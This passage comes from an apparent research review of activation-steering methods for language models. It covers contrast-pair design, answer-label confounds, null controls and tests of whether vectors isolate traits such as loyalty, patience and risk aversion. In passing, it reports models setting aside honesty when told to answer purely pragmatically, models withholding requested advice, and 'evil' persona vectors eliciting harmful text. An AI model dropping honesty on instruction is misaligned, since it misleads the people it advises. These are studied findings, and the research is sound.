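Personas changed empathy in yet another way. Telling Llama to be a "cynical person" lowered its score for emotional reactions by 0.55. Personas could change this score a lot while the activations barely moved along the matching vector. The three directions together also made up only about 3% of the squared length of the activation shifts that persona prompts caused, but this is less telling because much of each shift probably has nothing to do with empathy.

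Cadile and Ha and colleagues are therefore probably measuring different traits under one name. A model can acknowledge a victim's fear movingly but keep collecting coins, or stop to help without offering any comfort. The two traits may overlap, since adding Cadile's vector also made the model's language more empathetic. Neither paper compares the vectors directly, but doing so would be easy because both studies steered Qwen2.5-7B at about the same depth. A researcher could measure the angles between the vectors, then add each of the three supportive ones in the coin scenario. If the model became warmer but still ignored the victim, the vectors would be controlling style rather than priorities.

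### When the prompt sets the priority

Cadile's system prompts tell the model which goal comes first, so the contrast between them may largely reflect instruction-following. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) shows how much this kind of instruction can change. The study gave six models 100 questions about everyday problems, with and without an instruction to leave values out of the answer. In one question, a user has missed an important deadline at work and asks what to do. The added instruction is to give "a strictly pragmatic answer" about damage control and self-protection, without dwelling on ethics or honesty.

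The six models also served as evaluators, and each response received the label most often chosen by the five that hadn't written it. The table gives the number of responses out of 100. The last column counts both responses that gave the advice but openly objected to the instruction and responses that withheld the advice.

| Model | Purely pragmatic, no instruction | Purely pragmatic, with instruction | Resisted the instruction |
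|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 65 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 14 | 77 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 92 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 89 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4 | 96 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 82 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 usually resisted by objecting and then helping anyway (17 of 25 cases), while GPT-5 more often withheld the advice (16 of 21). Most of the remaining responses under the instruction presented values as practical concerns, for instance by recommending honesty to protect one's reputation. The evaluator models' ratings often differed on whether a response was purely pragmatic or only looked that way (agreement of 0.41, where 1 is perfect). Their ratings of whether a model had resisted were much more consistent (0.90), so the last column is the most reliable.

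These shifts are weak evidence of how much weight a model gives to honesty. One added instruction raised Qwen3.7-Max's pragmatic answers from 4 to 96, which mainly shows that the model follows instructions. DeepSeek-R1's responses include its reasoning, which is better evidence of what happened to the values. In 83 of its 100 responses, the reasoning mentioned the ethical concern and then set it aside as a condition of the task. The other 17 never mentioned the concern, and none of the 100 contained an objection.

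Stating the priority in the prompt could weaken a steering vector in a way that the finished answers don't reveal. If a model represents someone's distress under both a "wellbeing first" and an "efficiency first" prompt, the distress cancels out of the difference, leaving mostly the instruction to act on it or ignore it. The vector might then work well when the prompt sets a priority but poorly when the model has to set its own. Leaving the priority out of the prompt and putting the contrast in the options avoids this problem.

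### Money now or later

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used options of this kind to study whether a model favours the near or the distant future. In their short prompts, the model chooses, for example, whether an organisation should focus on "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or on "Culture-building and capability development", and neither option mentions time. In their longer prompts, the model chooses between sums of money, such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. Some of the longer prompts also include a deadline by which the investment has to pay off.

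Money makes it possible to calculate a price for waiting. Economists often describe people's choices with the formula

V = r / (1 + kt)

where V is what a reward r is worth today if it arrives in t days, and k measures impatience. On a standard questionnaire with 27 choices, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these values, $100 in 30 days is worth about $93 today to the model and $72 to a person, so the model looks very patient.

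A second method gave nearly the opposite result. The researchers varied the later reward until the model's answer switched, and these switching points implied a median k of 0.018, making the model less patient than people. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. How steeply the model discounts later rewards depends so much on how the researcher asks that a single value of k describes it poorly.

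To find out what else affects the choice, the researchers gave 30 models 960 versions of the investment question each. They varied the deadline, the size of the later reward, the order of the options, the labels (a and b or x and y) and the description of the situation. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model they later steered:

| Deadline | Chose the ten-year option | Same choice in both orders |
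|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 92% |
| 6 months | 0% | 100% |
| 1 year | 47% | 6% |
| 2 years | 50% | 0% |
| 5 years | 53% | 6% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% |

With a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option delivers its reward in time, so it is clearly the right answer. The model instead almost always chose whichever option was listed first. Without the order check, its average of about 50% would have looked like indifference between the sooner and later options. For this model, the labels and the size of the reward made hardly any difference, and the description of the situation had a moderate effect.

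The order of the options also distorted some models' preferences when there was no deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option 100% of the time when that option came second and 23% when it came first, for an average of 62%. The size of the reward mattered most for GPT-5.4, which chose the ten-year option 62.5% of the time when it paid $100,000 and always when it paid $300,000. A researcher who tested only the larger amount could not have detected a vector making GPT-5.4 more patient. Researchers should therefore test every contrast in both orders and with several reward amounts.

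The steering vector came from the short prompts without time words. A probe distinguished the near option from the distant one most accurately at layer 26 (99.2%), but, as in other cases, steering worked poorly at the layer where the trait was easiest to read. It worked best at layers 19 to 22. On 20 new two-option questions, the researchers measured the model's log odds of choosing the long-term option. The average rose from 0.17 to 1.39 at a dose of 50. For a question exactly at these averages, the probability would rise from 54% to 80%.

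The vector also affected free text. An evaluator model rated answers to 13 open questions from −10 (short-term) to 10 (long-term). At doses no higher than 50, steering in one direction raised the average rating by up to 2.7 points, and steering in the other lowered it by up to 5.7. At a dose of 60, the text became incoherent.

However, neither test measured how much more money the model would want in return for waiting. The steered answers used more words like "resilient" and "future-ready", and the evaluator model's scoring criteria included time-related keywords. The vector could be making the model use more business-strategy language without making it willing to wait any longer for money. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may capture features that merely accompany a preference for the future. Repeating the search for switching points with and without the vector, in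 both option orders, would show whether the preference itself had changed.

### Risk aversion

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, compare prompting with steering for a trait that economists often assign to simulated investors. Their steering direction is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of learned directions, only a few of which are active for any one text. They chose a feature labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts" from the 131,072 available for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and added its direction at a range of strengths.

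The model had to choose between an S&P 500 index fund, which has higher risk and potentially higher returns, and US Treasuries, which are low in both. The researchers either increased the dose or added an instruction to be more risk-averse by a set percentage (10%, 20%, 30% and so on). Both methods made the model more likely to choose Treasuries, but the probability rose gradually with the dose and in abrupt jumps with the instructed percentage. The jumps remained when the researchers used smaller steps with GPT-5.5, so neither a coarse scale nor a small model explains them.

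The smoothness comes partly from the method. A dose can change by any amount, and the network's output changes continuously with it, while going from "10%" to "20%" in the prompt replaces one piece of text with another. Smooth control is still useful because it lets a researcher set a simulated investor's caution at an intermediate level, but it doesn't show that the feature isolates risk aversion better than the prompt does.

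To test whether the prompt isolated risk aversion, Chen and colleagues grouped 7,278 of the features into 46 financial topics and measured how much each topic changed when the model was told to be 100% more risk-averse. Risk aversion changed most, but other topics also changed, by up to about half as much. One was beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market. Some of this is expected, because a cautious investor has good reason to think about beta. The test also favours feature steering, which by design changes one feature directly at the chosen layer.

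Two control questions are more convincing because risk aversion shouldn't affect the answers. In one, the model chooses between projects worth $12 million and $7 million that carry the same risk. In the other, it says whether bond prices rise or fall when interest rates go up. With feature steering, the model kept choosing the correct answer at every strength tested. Prompting could make it answer either question incorrectly, and it chose the $7 million project when the instruction to be more risk-averse was strong enough.

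Obedience may be part of the reason, since a model told to be much more risk-averse may choose an answer that seems cautious even when neither option is safer. Other studies of priorities could add controls like these. For loyalty, a researcher could ask the model to choose between two jobs when no friend is involved.

The control questions also help rule out an effect of option order. Treasuries were option 2, so a vector that only made the answer "2" more likely would have looked like risk aversion. But under feature steering, the model kept choosing the better project, which was option 1. A general tendency to do less could explain the result for Yap's risk-taking vector, but it can't explain this one, because both investment options require the model to act.

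It is still unclear whether the feature represents risk aversion or a broader caution. Its label covers avoidance "in various contexts", and a model steered with it might also turn down a harmless invitation or refuse to give a medical opinion, which questions about finance can't test. The investment prompt also gives no figures for the returns, so the experiment doesn't show how much extra return the steered model would require before taking the risk. Stating a return for each option and raising the S&P 500 fund's return until the model switched to it would measure this at every dose.

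## Building the contrast: wording, answer format and reading position

Even within one design, a researcher can turn the same question into many contrast pairs. In the theft example, the loyal side might begin with an instruction to put friends first, show the model a few loyal answers to imitate, or end with the loyal answer already filled in. The answer might be a letter or a paragraph. The researcher must also decide which tokens to read, how many pairs to use and who writes them. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the number of examples, the layer and the reading position among the main differences between steering methods, so two vectors labelled "loyalty" may have little in common.

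### Instructions, examples and filled-in answers

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how much the form of the prompt matters. They built pairs of prompts from three components. An instruction encourages the trait on one side of the pair and discourages it on the other. Five solved examples show answers with the trait on one side and without it on the other. A prefilled answer ends the prompt with "A", "B", "Yes" or "No", so the model doesn't have to produce it. This gives seven possible combinations, since a prompt with none of the components would be identical on both sides.

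| Prompt type | What differs between the two sides | Reading position |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled | Answer | Answer token |
| Instruction | Instruction | Last token of the prompt |
| Examples | Five examples | Last token of the prompt |
| Prefilled + instruction | Answer and instruction | Answer token |
| Prefilled + examples | Answer and examples | Answer token |
| Instruction + examples | Instruction and examples | Last token of the prompt |
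| Prefilled + instruction + examples | All three | Answer token |

The experiments used 36 datasets, each with 1,000 two-choice questions about one behaviour. In a dataset on short-sightedness, for example, the model chooses between $10 now and $100 after a week. For every dataset and prompt type, Braun and colleagues built a vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They added it at a dose of 1 and measured how far it shifted the log odds of the trait answer on 500 other questions. These test questions all had the same plain form, with no instruction or examples.

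Every prompt type moved the answers towards the trait on average, and none was clearly better than the rest. But every type also moved many answers the wrong way. Braun's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives these ranges across the seven types:

| Datasets | Average change in log odds | Answers that moved the wrong way |
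|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Above zero for every type | 29% to 43% |
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| Six least steerable | Below zero for some types | About half |

A change of 2.12 would raise the chance of the trait answer from 50% to 89%, and a change of 3.15 would raise it to 96%. In individual datasets, the share of answers that moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50%. The behaviour therefore mattered far more than the prompt type. A dataset that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Individual questions were less predictable, and vectors built from examples alone tended to work best on questions where many other vectors worked worst.

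Although the vectors performed about equally well, they pointed in very different directions, with cosines between prompt types ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. The highest values (0.61 to 0.86) were between the three types that combine a prefilled answer with something else. The three types without a prefilled answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with each other. The thesis suggests that vectors from prefilled prompts differ from the others because a model about to choose an answer is doing a different computation from one that has just read the answer and is about to continue.

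Braun concludes that steering depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that prompt wording has a limited effect. This is convincing for the size of the steering effect, at least in this model and on multiple-choice questions, though the test format resembled the prefilled type and may have favoured it. Wording may still matter for isolating a trait. When two vectors have a cosine of 0.07, no single direction can make up much more than half of the squared length of both. At least one of them must therefore contain a lot besides the trait, even if both raise the same score.

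### Why agreement between pairs predicts steering

The best predictor of how well steering worked in these experiments was how similar in direction the pairs' activation differences were. Braun and colleagues computed the difference between the two activations in each pair, then measured its cosine similarity to the final steering vector. Datasets with higher cosines had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

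Two invented sets of pairs illustrate the reason. In the first, the differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), so the vector is (3, 0) and resembles both. In the second, they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), so the vector is (1, 0). All four differences are equally long, but in the second set most of the length cancels out. The vector therefore describes both pairs poorly, and adding it to a new activation makes only a small part of the change represented by either difference.

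The real data show the same cancellation. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, while in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, these ratios would put a typical difference about 60 degrees from the vector in the first group and more than 75 degrees in the second.

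A related predictor is how well the vector separates the two sides. The researcher scores every activation along the vector and computes

d′ = (difference between the two average scores) / √(average of the two variances)

In the invented loyalty example, the loyal scores (8, 9 and 13) have an average of 10 and a variance of 7, and the disloyal scores (3, 5 and 7) have an average of 5 and a variance of 4, so d′ is 5/√5.5, or about 2.1. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, which takes most disloyal activations into the loyal group if the two groups are tight and far apart. If the groups are wide and overlap, that amount is too small for some activations and unnecessary for others.

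A model can distinguish the two sides even when they separate poorly along the steering vector. For one of the less steerable datasets, the thesis shows that a classifier could find another direction that separated them completely. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for reading a trait differs from the best one for steering. The link between agreement among pairs and steerability is also only correlational. Both could result from the model having one consistent direction for the behaviour, in which case rewriting the prompts to make the pairs agree might not improve steering.

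Similarly, prompts with an instruction gave much higher agreement than prompts with only a prefilled answer, but steered no better. This is probably because every pair uses the same two instructions, which affect the activations in much the same way each time, whether or not that effect is related to the trait. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt type, but misleading for choosing between prompt types. Balancing the answer letters can, by contrast, lower agreement. If the loyal answer is "A" in half of the pairs and "B" in the other half, the letters shift the differences in opposite directions, but their effects cancel out in the vector.

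### How many pairs, and who writes them

The thesis tested how many pairs are needed for a stable vector by comparing vectors from small random samples with a vector from 500 pairs. With prefilled answers alone, 100 pairs gave a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the 500-pair vector for most datasets, and 150 pairs gave one above 0.95. The vectors for less steerable behaviours needed more pairs to stabilise. With only 5 to 30 pairs, the vectors varied too much between samples to show the differences between prompt types.

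Instructions made the vectors settle much faster. In most datasets, prompts with an instruction and no prefilled answer reached a cosine above 0.95 with ten pairs. This only shows that ten more pairs with the same instruction would give the same vector, so it doesn't establish that ten pairs are enough. Using several wordings of the instruction is a better safeguard than using hundreds of questions under one wording, which is a good reason for the persona-vector pipeline to use five pairs of system prompts.

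Adding more pairs also doesn't correct for a consistent, unintended difference between the two sides. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of how personas affect safety, used 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits and matched the sentences for length, topic and grammatical structure.

When a language model writes the prompts, the choice of model makes some difference. *PERSONA* tested this by having four models write the contrasting system prompts for its personality vectors. It then steered the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each set of vectors and scored it on a personality benchmark.

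| Method or model that wrote the prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| No vector, simple personality prompt | 8.39 |
| Vectors, Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |
| Vectors, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Vectors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Vectors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |

The paper describes the method as robust to the choice of writer, since even the smallest model's prompts beat the simple personality prompt. But scores rise steadily with the size of the Qwen models, and the smallest achieved less than half of Claude's improvement (0.54 points compared with 1.21). The benchmark also measures only how strongly the trait appears, so a weaker writer might produce exaggerated characters that score well but mix several traits together. Cosines between the four sets of vectors would have helped to show whether the writers were capturing the same thing.

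### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

The kind of text that surrounds the trait also affects the vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared three kinds for the evil trait, using the OLMo-3 base model:

- **Description.** This is the character description of Alex followed by a hypothetical, such as what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet.
- **Dialogue.** The prompt gives example conversations in which Alex shows the trait, then starts a new everyday conversation and stops just before Alex's turn.
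- **Narration.** The prompt gives example stories and a neutral situation, such as someone gaining access to a lot of private information, and the model continues it as a story. Two to five example stories worked better than one.

They filtered the responses as in the persona-vector pipeline and made a pooled vector from all three kinds. They tested every vector on new prompts of each kind, and ran the whole comparison twice with a different evaluator model each time. The gains below are increases in the evil score (0 to 100), averaged over the three kinds of test. The filter and coherence results come from the run with GPT-4.1 mini.

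| Source of the vector | Pairs that passed the filter | Gain, GPT-4.1 mini | Gain, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Coherence when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 72% | 12.8 | 14.1 | 56.0 |
| Dialogue | 14% | 9.9 | 19.2 | 70.7 |
| Narration | 28% | 12.2 | 13.5 | 71.6 |
| Pooled | – | 12.4 | 17.3 | 64.4 |

Descriptions are the most efficient, since 100 usable pairs would take about 140 attempts with descriptions and over 700 with dialogues. The ranking by steering effect is much less certain. Dialogue came last with GPT-4.1 mini as the evaluator and first with DeepSeek. Changing the evaluator barely changed the vectors (cosines of 0.93 to 0.99), so the reversal probably comes from how the two evaluators scored the steered answers. The pooled vector was never the best on average, but it was close to the best with both evaluators, so pooling is a sensible default.

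A vector could work on a different kind of text from the one it came from. With GPT-4.1 mini as evaluator, the narration vector raised the evil score in dialogues by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the dialogue vector. But the description, narration and dialogue vectors had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, and they brought out different kinds of evil. Harm as a means to an end was the most common kind with every vector. The description vector produced more attacks in response to a challenge, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism.

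These associations didn't carry over to another model, Apertus-8B, where the dialogue vector produced more sadism. So researchers can't assume that stories always bring out one side of a trait and descriptions another. A better approach is to list the forms the trait can take, such as loyalty to a friend, an employer or a cause, and count how often each appears in the responses before averaging them.

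### Letter answers and free text

A vector built from letter answers may represent the letter rather than the behaviour. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built the vectors with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters stood for in the test questions.

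A vector that represents "expected" should raise the probability of whichever letter now has that meaning, while one that represents the letter C should keep raising the probability of C. The table averages over three contrasts, such as taboo to expected, and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each number is the change in the difference between the two answers' log probabilities, minus the effect of random vectors.

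| Meanings of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The vectors mostly followed the letters. In two of the five new arrangements, they moved the answers away from the intended meaning on average. Replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3 produced the same effect, so the vectors seem to represent something like "the third label". Changing the order of the lines on the page made no such difference.

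On another dataset, about everyday social norms, the vectors followed the meaning rather than the letter. The choice of layer may partly explain the difference. Gao and colleagues used middle layers for that dataset and layers about three quarters of the way through the network for the first one, where the letter effect appeared mainly in the later layers. Using a middle layer and varying the letter assignment from pair to pair would both be sensible precautions.

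Free-text answers avoid the letters used in multiple choice, but the two sides of the contrast can then differ in length, tone and vocabulary. Multiple-choice and free-text tests can also give different results on whether a vector works, so one can't safely replace the other.

### Which tokens to read

When the answer is a letter, the natural place to read the activation is at the letter or just before it, and the position has to be the same on both sides of the contrast. Raj defines this position by its role in the prompt instead of by counting tokens, because different models split the same text into tokens differently.

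Choosing the reading position by counting tokens can go badly wrong. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which built vectors for whether a model treats a prompt as a test, found that a fixed position often landed on filler tokens or on the marker that ends the text. It switched to the closing parenthesis after the answer letter and located it separately for each model.

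With free text, researchers usually average over all the tokens of the response, as the persona-vector pipeline does. Suppose a loyal and a disloyal answer are each 50 tokens long. They differ in loyalty by 10 units at only five tokens, while the loyal answer is warmer by 1 unit at every token. The average difference is then 1 unit of loyalty and 1 unit of warmth. Averaging over only the five relevant tokens would give 10 units of loyalty and 1 of warmth, but the researcher would first have to find those tokens.

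Reading the activation at the last token of the prompt avoids this dilution because the model hasn't written anything yet, but that activation may reflect the instruction more than the behaviour that follows. Nobody appears to have compared a single token with an average over the response on the same pairs, so it would be worth building both vectors and testing each on held-out situations.

The layer can matter even more than the token. *PERSONA* tried five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the same dose. The average trait score was 71.4 at layer 20 and between 50.5 and 56.9 at layers 5, 10, 15 and 25. Carelessness scored 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. A researcher who tried only layer 15 or 25 could easily have blamed the prompts for the low carelessness score.

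### When the vector encodes the answer label

The letter problem is one case of a more general problem. If the examples with the trait mostly end in one answer and the examples without it mostly end in another, the vector will contain the difference between the answers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) gives an extreme example from logic.

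In one test, models judged whether a second statement follows from a first (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". A small Llama model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got over 99% of the entailment questions right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

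To repair this, Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from the model's successes and failures. According to one of the paper's appendices, both groups consisted of 100 contradiction questions. The model had answered one group correctly with the help of examples and the other incorrectly without them, so every success ended in "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment". Another part of the paper describes the groups differently, so the exact method is uncertain.

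The first row below shows these counts, and the other two are invented for comparison. The last column is the share of successes that end in "contradiction" minus the share of failures that do. It roughly indicates how much of the label remains in the difference in means.

| Prompt set | Successes ending in "contradiction" | Failures ending in "contradiction" | Label difference |
|---|---|---|---|
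| Yuan and Vlachos | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Partly mixed | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Balanced | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 |

When the researchers added the vector only to contradiction questions, accuracy rose to 100%. This looks like a complete repair, but a model that says "contradiction" every time would also get 100%. To tell the two apart, Yuan and Vlachos propose a test called cross-rule transfer:

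1. Find related types of question that use the same answer labels and that the unsteered model already gets right at least 95% of the time.
2. Add the vector to all of these questions.
3. Count how many answers become wrong, and which label the wrong answers have.
4. If accuracy stays above 95%, the vector passes. If accuracy falls and the errors are mostly the label that the vector was meant to encourage, the vector is pushing the label.

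The Llama model's vector failed clearly. These are its answers to 500 questions for which "entailment" was always correct:

| | Answered "entailment" | Answered "contradiction" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the vector | 498 | 2 | 99.6% |
| With the vector | 202 | 298 | 40.4% |

Further tests support the same explanation. When the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label, steering only the label produced the full improvement on contradictions, while steering only the reasoning produced none. Directly raising the score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tests.

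The main weakness is the dose. The collapse occurred at 1.5, and the paper is inconsistent about smaller doses. According to the text, no dose fixed the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but a table reports 100% accuracy at doses from 0.25 to 1. A smaller dose might therefore have passed the test. Even so, passing would prove only that the vector doesn't force one label on every question, not that the model reasons better.

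Yuan and Vlachos tried two simple fixes, but neither removed the problem. When they replaced the difference in means with the direction along which the activations varied most, accuracy on the entailment questions still fell to 44.2%. When they renamed the labels "Yes" and "No" or "A" and "B", the model still missed every contradiction and the vectors still lined up with the labels.

They suggest three other fixes but report no results for them. One is to balance the labels within each group, as in the last row of the count table. Another is to remove the part of the vector that directly changes the labels' scores. The third is to swap the labels in the examples, so that the same reasoning sometimes ends in one label and sometimes in the other.

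Gao and colleagues provide some support for removing part of the vector. In their experiments, a component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing that component may therefore eliminate most of the letter effect and keep most of the vector, but it could also weaken the trait if the model expresses the trait through the same component.

Balancing is easier for a trait like loyalty than for the logic questions, because the researcher can reword the question. If the question is always whether the witness reports the friend, the loyal answer is always "No", and the vector may simply make the model say "No" more often. The researcher can instead ask in half of the pairs whether the witness keeps quiet, which makes "Yes" the loyal answer there. For cross-rule transfer, the researcher could use yes-or-no questions that don't involve loyalty, such as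 whether a shop that closes at six is open at seven.

### Checks before extraction

- Compare the two sides of each pair for accidental differences. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a method for building contrasts automatically, lists length, grammar, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task as common ones.
- Count how often each answer label appears on each side, and reword or relabel questions until the shares match.
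- Run the unsteered model on both sides and confirm that its behaviour differs in the trait.
- If the prompts include an instruction, write several versions of it and spread them evenly over the questions.
- Print the token at the reading position for every pair, in every model.
- Set aside some questions that use the same answer labels, have nothing to do with the trait and are easy for the unsteered model.

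## Testing whether a direction isolates the trait

Careful prompts make it more likely that a vector represents the intended trait, but only testing the vector can show whether it does. The simplest alternative explanation to rule out is that adding any vector of the same size would have had the same effect.

### Null controls

A null control is a vector with no intended connection to the trait. If it changes the trait score as much as the steering vector does, the steering vector's effect is no evidence about the trait. Raj ran three kinds of null control on 109 interventions, each with a model, behaviour, layer and dose that Raj had already fixed using other data:

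- **Norm-matched controls** are random directions with the same length as the steering vector. They test whether the size of the push explains the effect.
- **Label-shuffled controls** come from the same contrast pairs, but a coin toss decides for each pair whether to swap its two sides. They test whether any direction along which these examples differ would work.
- **Disruption-matched controls** are random directions with a dose that disturbs the model's other behaviour as much as the steering vector does. Raj measured the change in next-token probabilities on 48 prompts about other behaviours and adjusted the dose until the two changes were within 10% of each other.

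The steering vectors moved the probability of the trait answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. The table pools the control results for Raj's four models. Each intervention had 20 controls of each kind, and the last column counts the interventions in which the steering vector's gain was above the 97.5th percentile of those 20.

| Control | Average gain from the control | Steering vector clearly better |
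|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | 0.1 points | 96% |
| Label-shuffled | 0.1 points | 72% |
| Disruption-matched | 0.3 points | 84% |

The label-shuffled controls average almost zero, yet they are the hardest to beat. *SteerCheck* (2026), a protocol for checking steering claims, suggests this is probably because shuffling the labels can leave much of the original direction in place. The difference for each pair can be written as v + e, where v is the steering vector and e is specific to the pair. After shuffling the labels and averaging over n pairs, the v parts mostly cancel, leaving about |v|/√n, and the e parts likewise leave about |e|/√n. Rescaling then restores the original length, so the proportion of v in the result doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

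In the datasets that Braun and colleagues found easiest to steer, a typical difference was twice as long as the vector v, which makes e about √3 times as long as v. A typical shuffled vector then has a cosine of either 0.5 or −0.5 with the original, since 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5 and both signs are equally likely. Some shuffled vectors therefore strengthen the trait while others weaken it, and these effects can cancel in the average. Researchers should look at the spread of these controls as well as their mean.

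Passing all three controls shows that the direction matters, but not that the named trait is responsible. For example, a "loyalty" vector that mainly adds warmth would raise loyalty ratings even when random vectors wouldn't. Raj similarly concludes only that the effect depends on the learned direction, which need not be the model's only representation of the behaviour.

Psychologists call the missing evidence discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that a tool for measuring depression lacks it if the tool predicts anxiety equally well. For a steering vector, the corresponding control is a vector for a neighbouring trait.

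### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun developed such a control, the competing-target test, and applied it to Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. Kantians judge an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarians judge it by the welfare it produces. Both might refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats a person merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. Since the two theories often lead to the same verdict, Xu and Sun scored the reasons instead of the verdicts.

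They used published moral dilemmas and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. The neutral instruction was "Give a decision and a concise explanation of the reasons for it". A second instruction asked for the same thing under a named theory, and a third also defined the theory. The test has four steps:

1. Build a vector for each theory in the same way from the same situations. Xu and Sun took the difference between the activations under the defining instruction and the neutral one, at the last token of the prompt.
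2. Steer the model with each vector on held-out situations, and score every response for both theories. An evaluator model gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three criteria: using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation, and supporting the conclusion with it. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1.
3. Compute the selectivity and specificity of the vectors.
4. Check that telling the model which theory to use raises that theory's score and lowers the other's. This is the positive control, and without it a failure could simply mean that the scoring can't separate the theories.

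The two measures answer slightly different questions. Selectivity compares two scores under one vector:

selectivity = change in the target's score − change in the competing target's score

Specificity compares one score under two vectors:

specificity = target's score under its own vector − target's score under the competing vector

Averaged over the two targets, they give the same number, because the unsteered scores cancel.

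Suppose a researcher runs the test on loyalty and fairness as reasons for what the witness does about the friend's theft. These invented scores show a failure:

| Condition | Loyalty score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Instruction to put loyalty first | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Instruction to put fairness first | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Loyalty vector | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Fairness vector | 0.58 | 0.57 |
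| Random vector | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The loyalty vector raises the loyalty score by 0.20, compared with 0.01 for the random vector, so it easily passes an ordinary null control. But the fairness vector raises the loyalty score nearly as much. The specificity is 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02 for loyalty and 0.57 − 0.55 = 0.02 for fairness. Each instruction has a selectivity of 0.50 − (−0.30) = 0.80, so the scoring can distinguish loyalty from fairness. Both vectors seem to make the model give more moral reasons of any kind.

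Averaging specificity over both targets matters because one vector may be stronger than the other. Suppose neither the Kantian nor the utilitarian vector is specific to its theory. Steering with either one at strength 1 raises the Kantian score by 0.10 and the utilitarian score by 0.08, but the Kantian vector has strength 2 and the utilitarian vector has strength 1. Specificity for the Kantian target is then 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, which wrongly suggests that the Kantian vector isolates its trait. For the utilitarian target it is 0.08 − 0.16 = −0.08. The average is 0.01, close to the true value of zero.

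Xu and Sun set the smallest useful difference at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on the six-point scale. They required the same gain over the unsteered response before calling a vector useful. They then used an equivalence test, which a study can pass only if its data rule out a difference of useful size. This is stricter than failing to find a difference, which often happens in small or noisy studies even when the difference is real. Xu and Sun resampled the situations 10,000 times and classed a pair of vectors as below the margin if the upper 95% bound on its specificity was under 1/12 and a second statistical test agreed. If the data were inconclusive, they classed the pair as undetermined.

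### Two vectors with nearly the same effect

Instructions separated the two theories almost perfectly, but vectors barely separated them. The table gives results for 32 held-out situations, with difference-in-means vectors applied at the largest dose in the main experiment.

| Measure | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of naming the theory in the prompt | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
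| Selectivity of also defining it | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Average specificity of the vectors | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Upper 95% bound on specificity | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Responses identical under both vectors | 5% | 8% | 33% |

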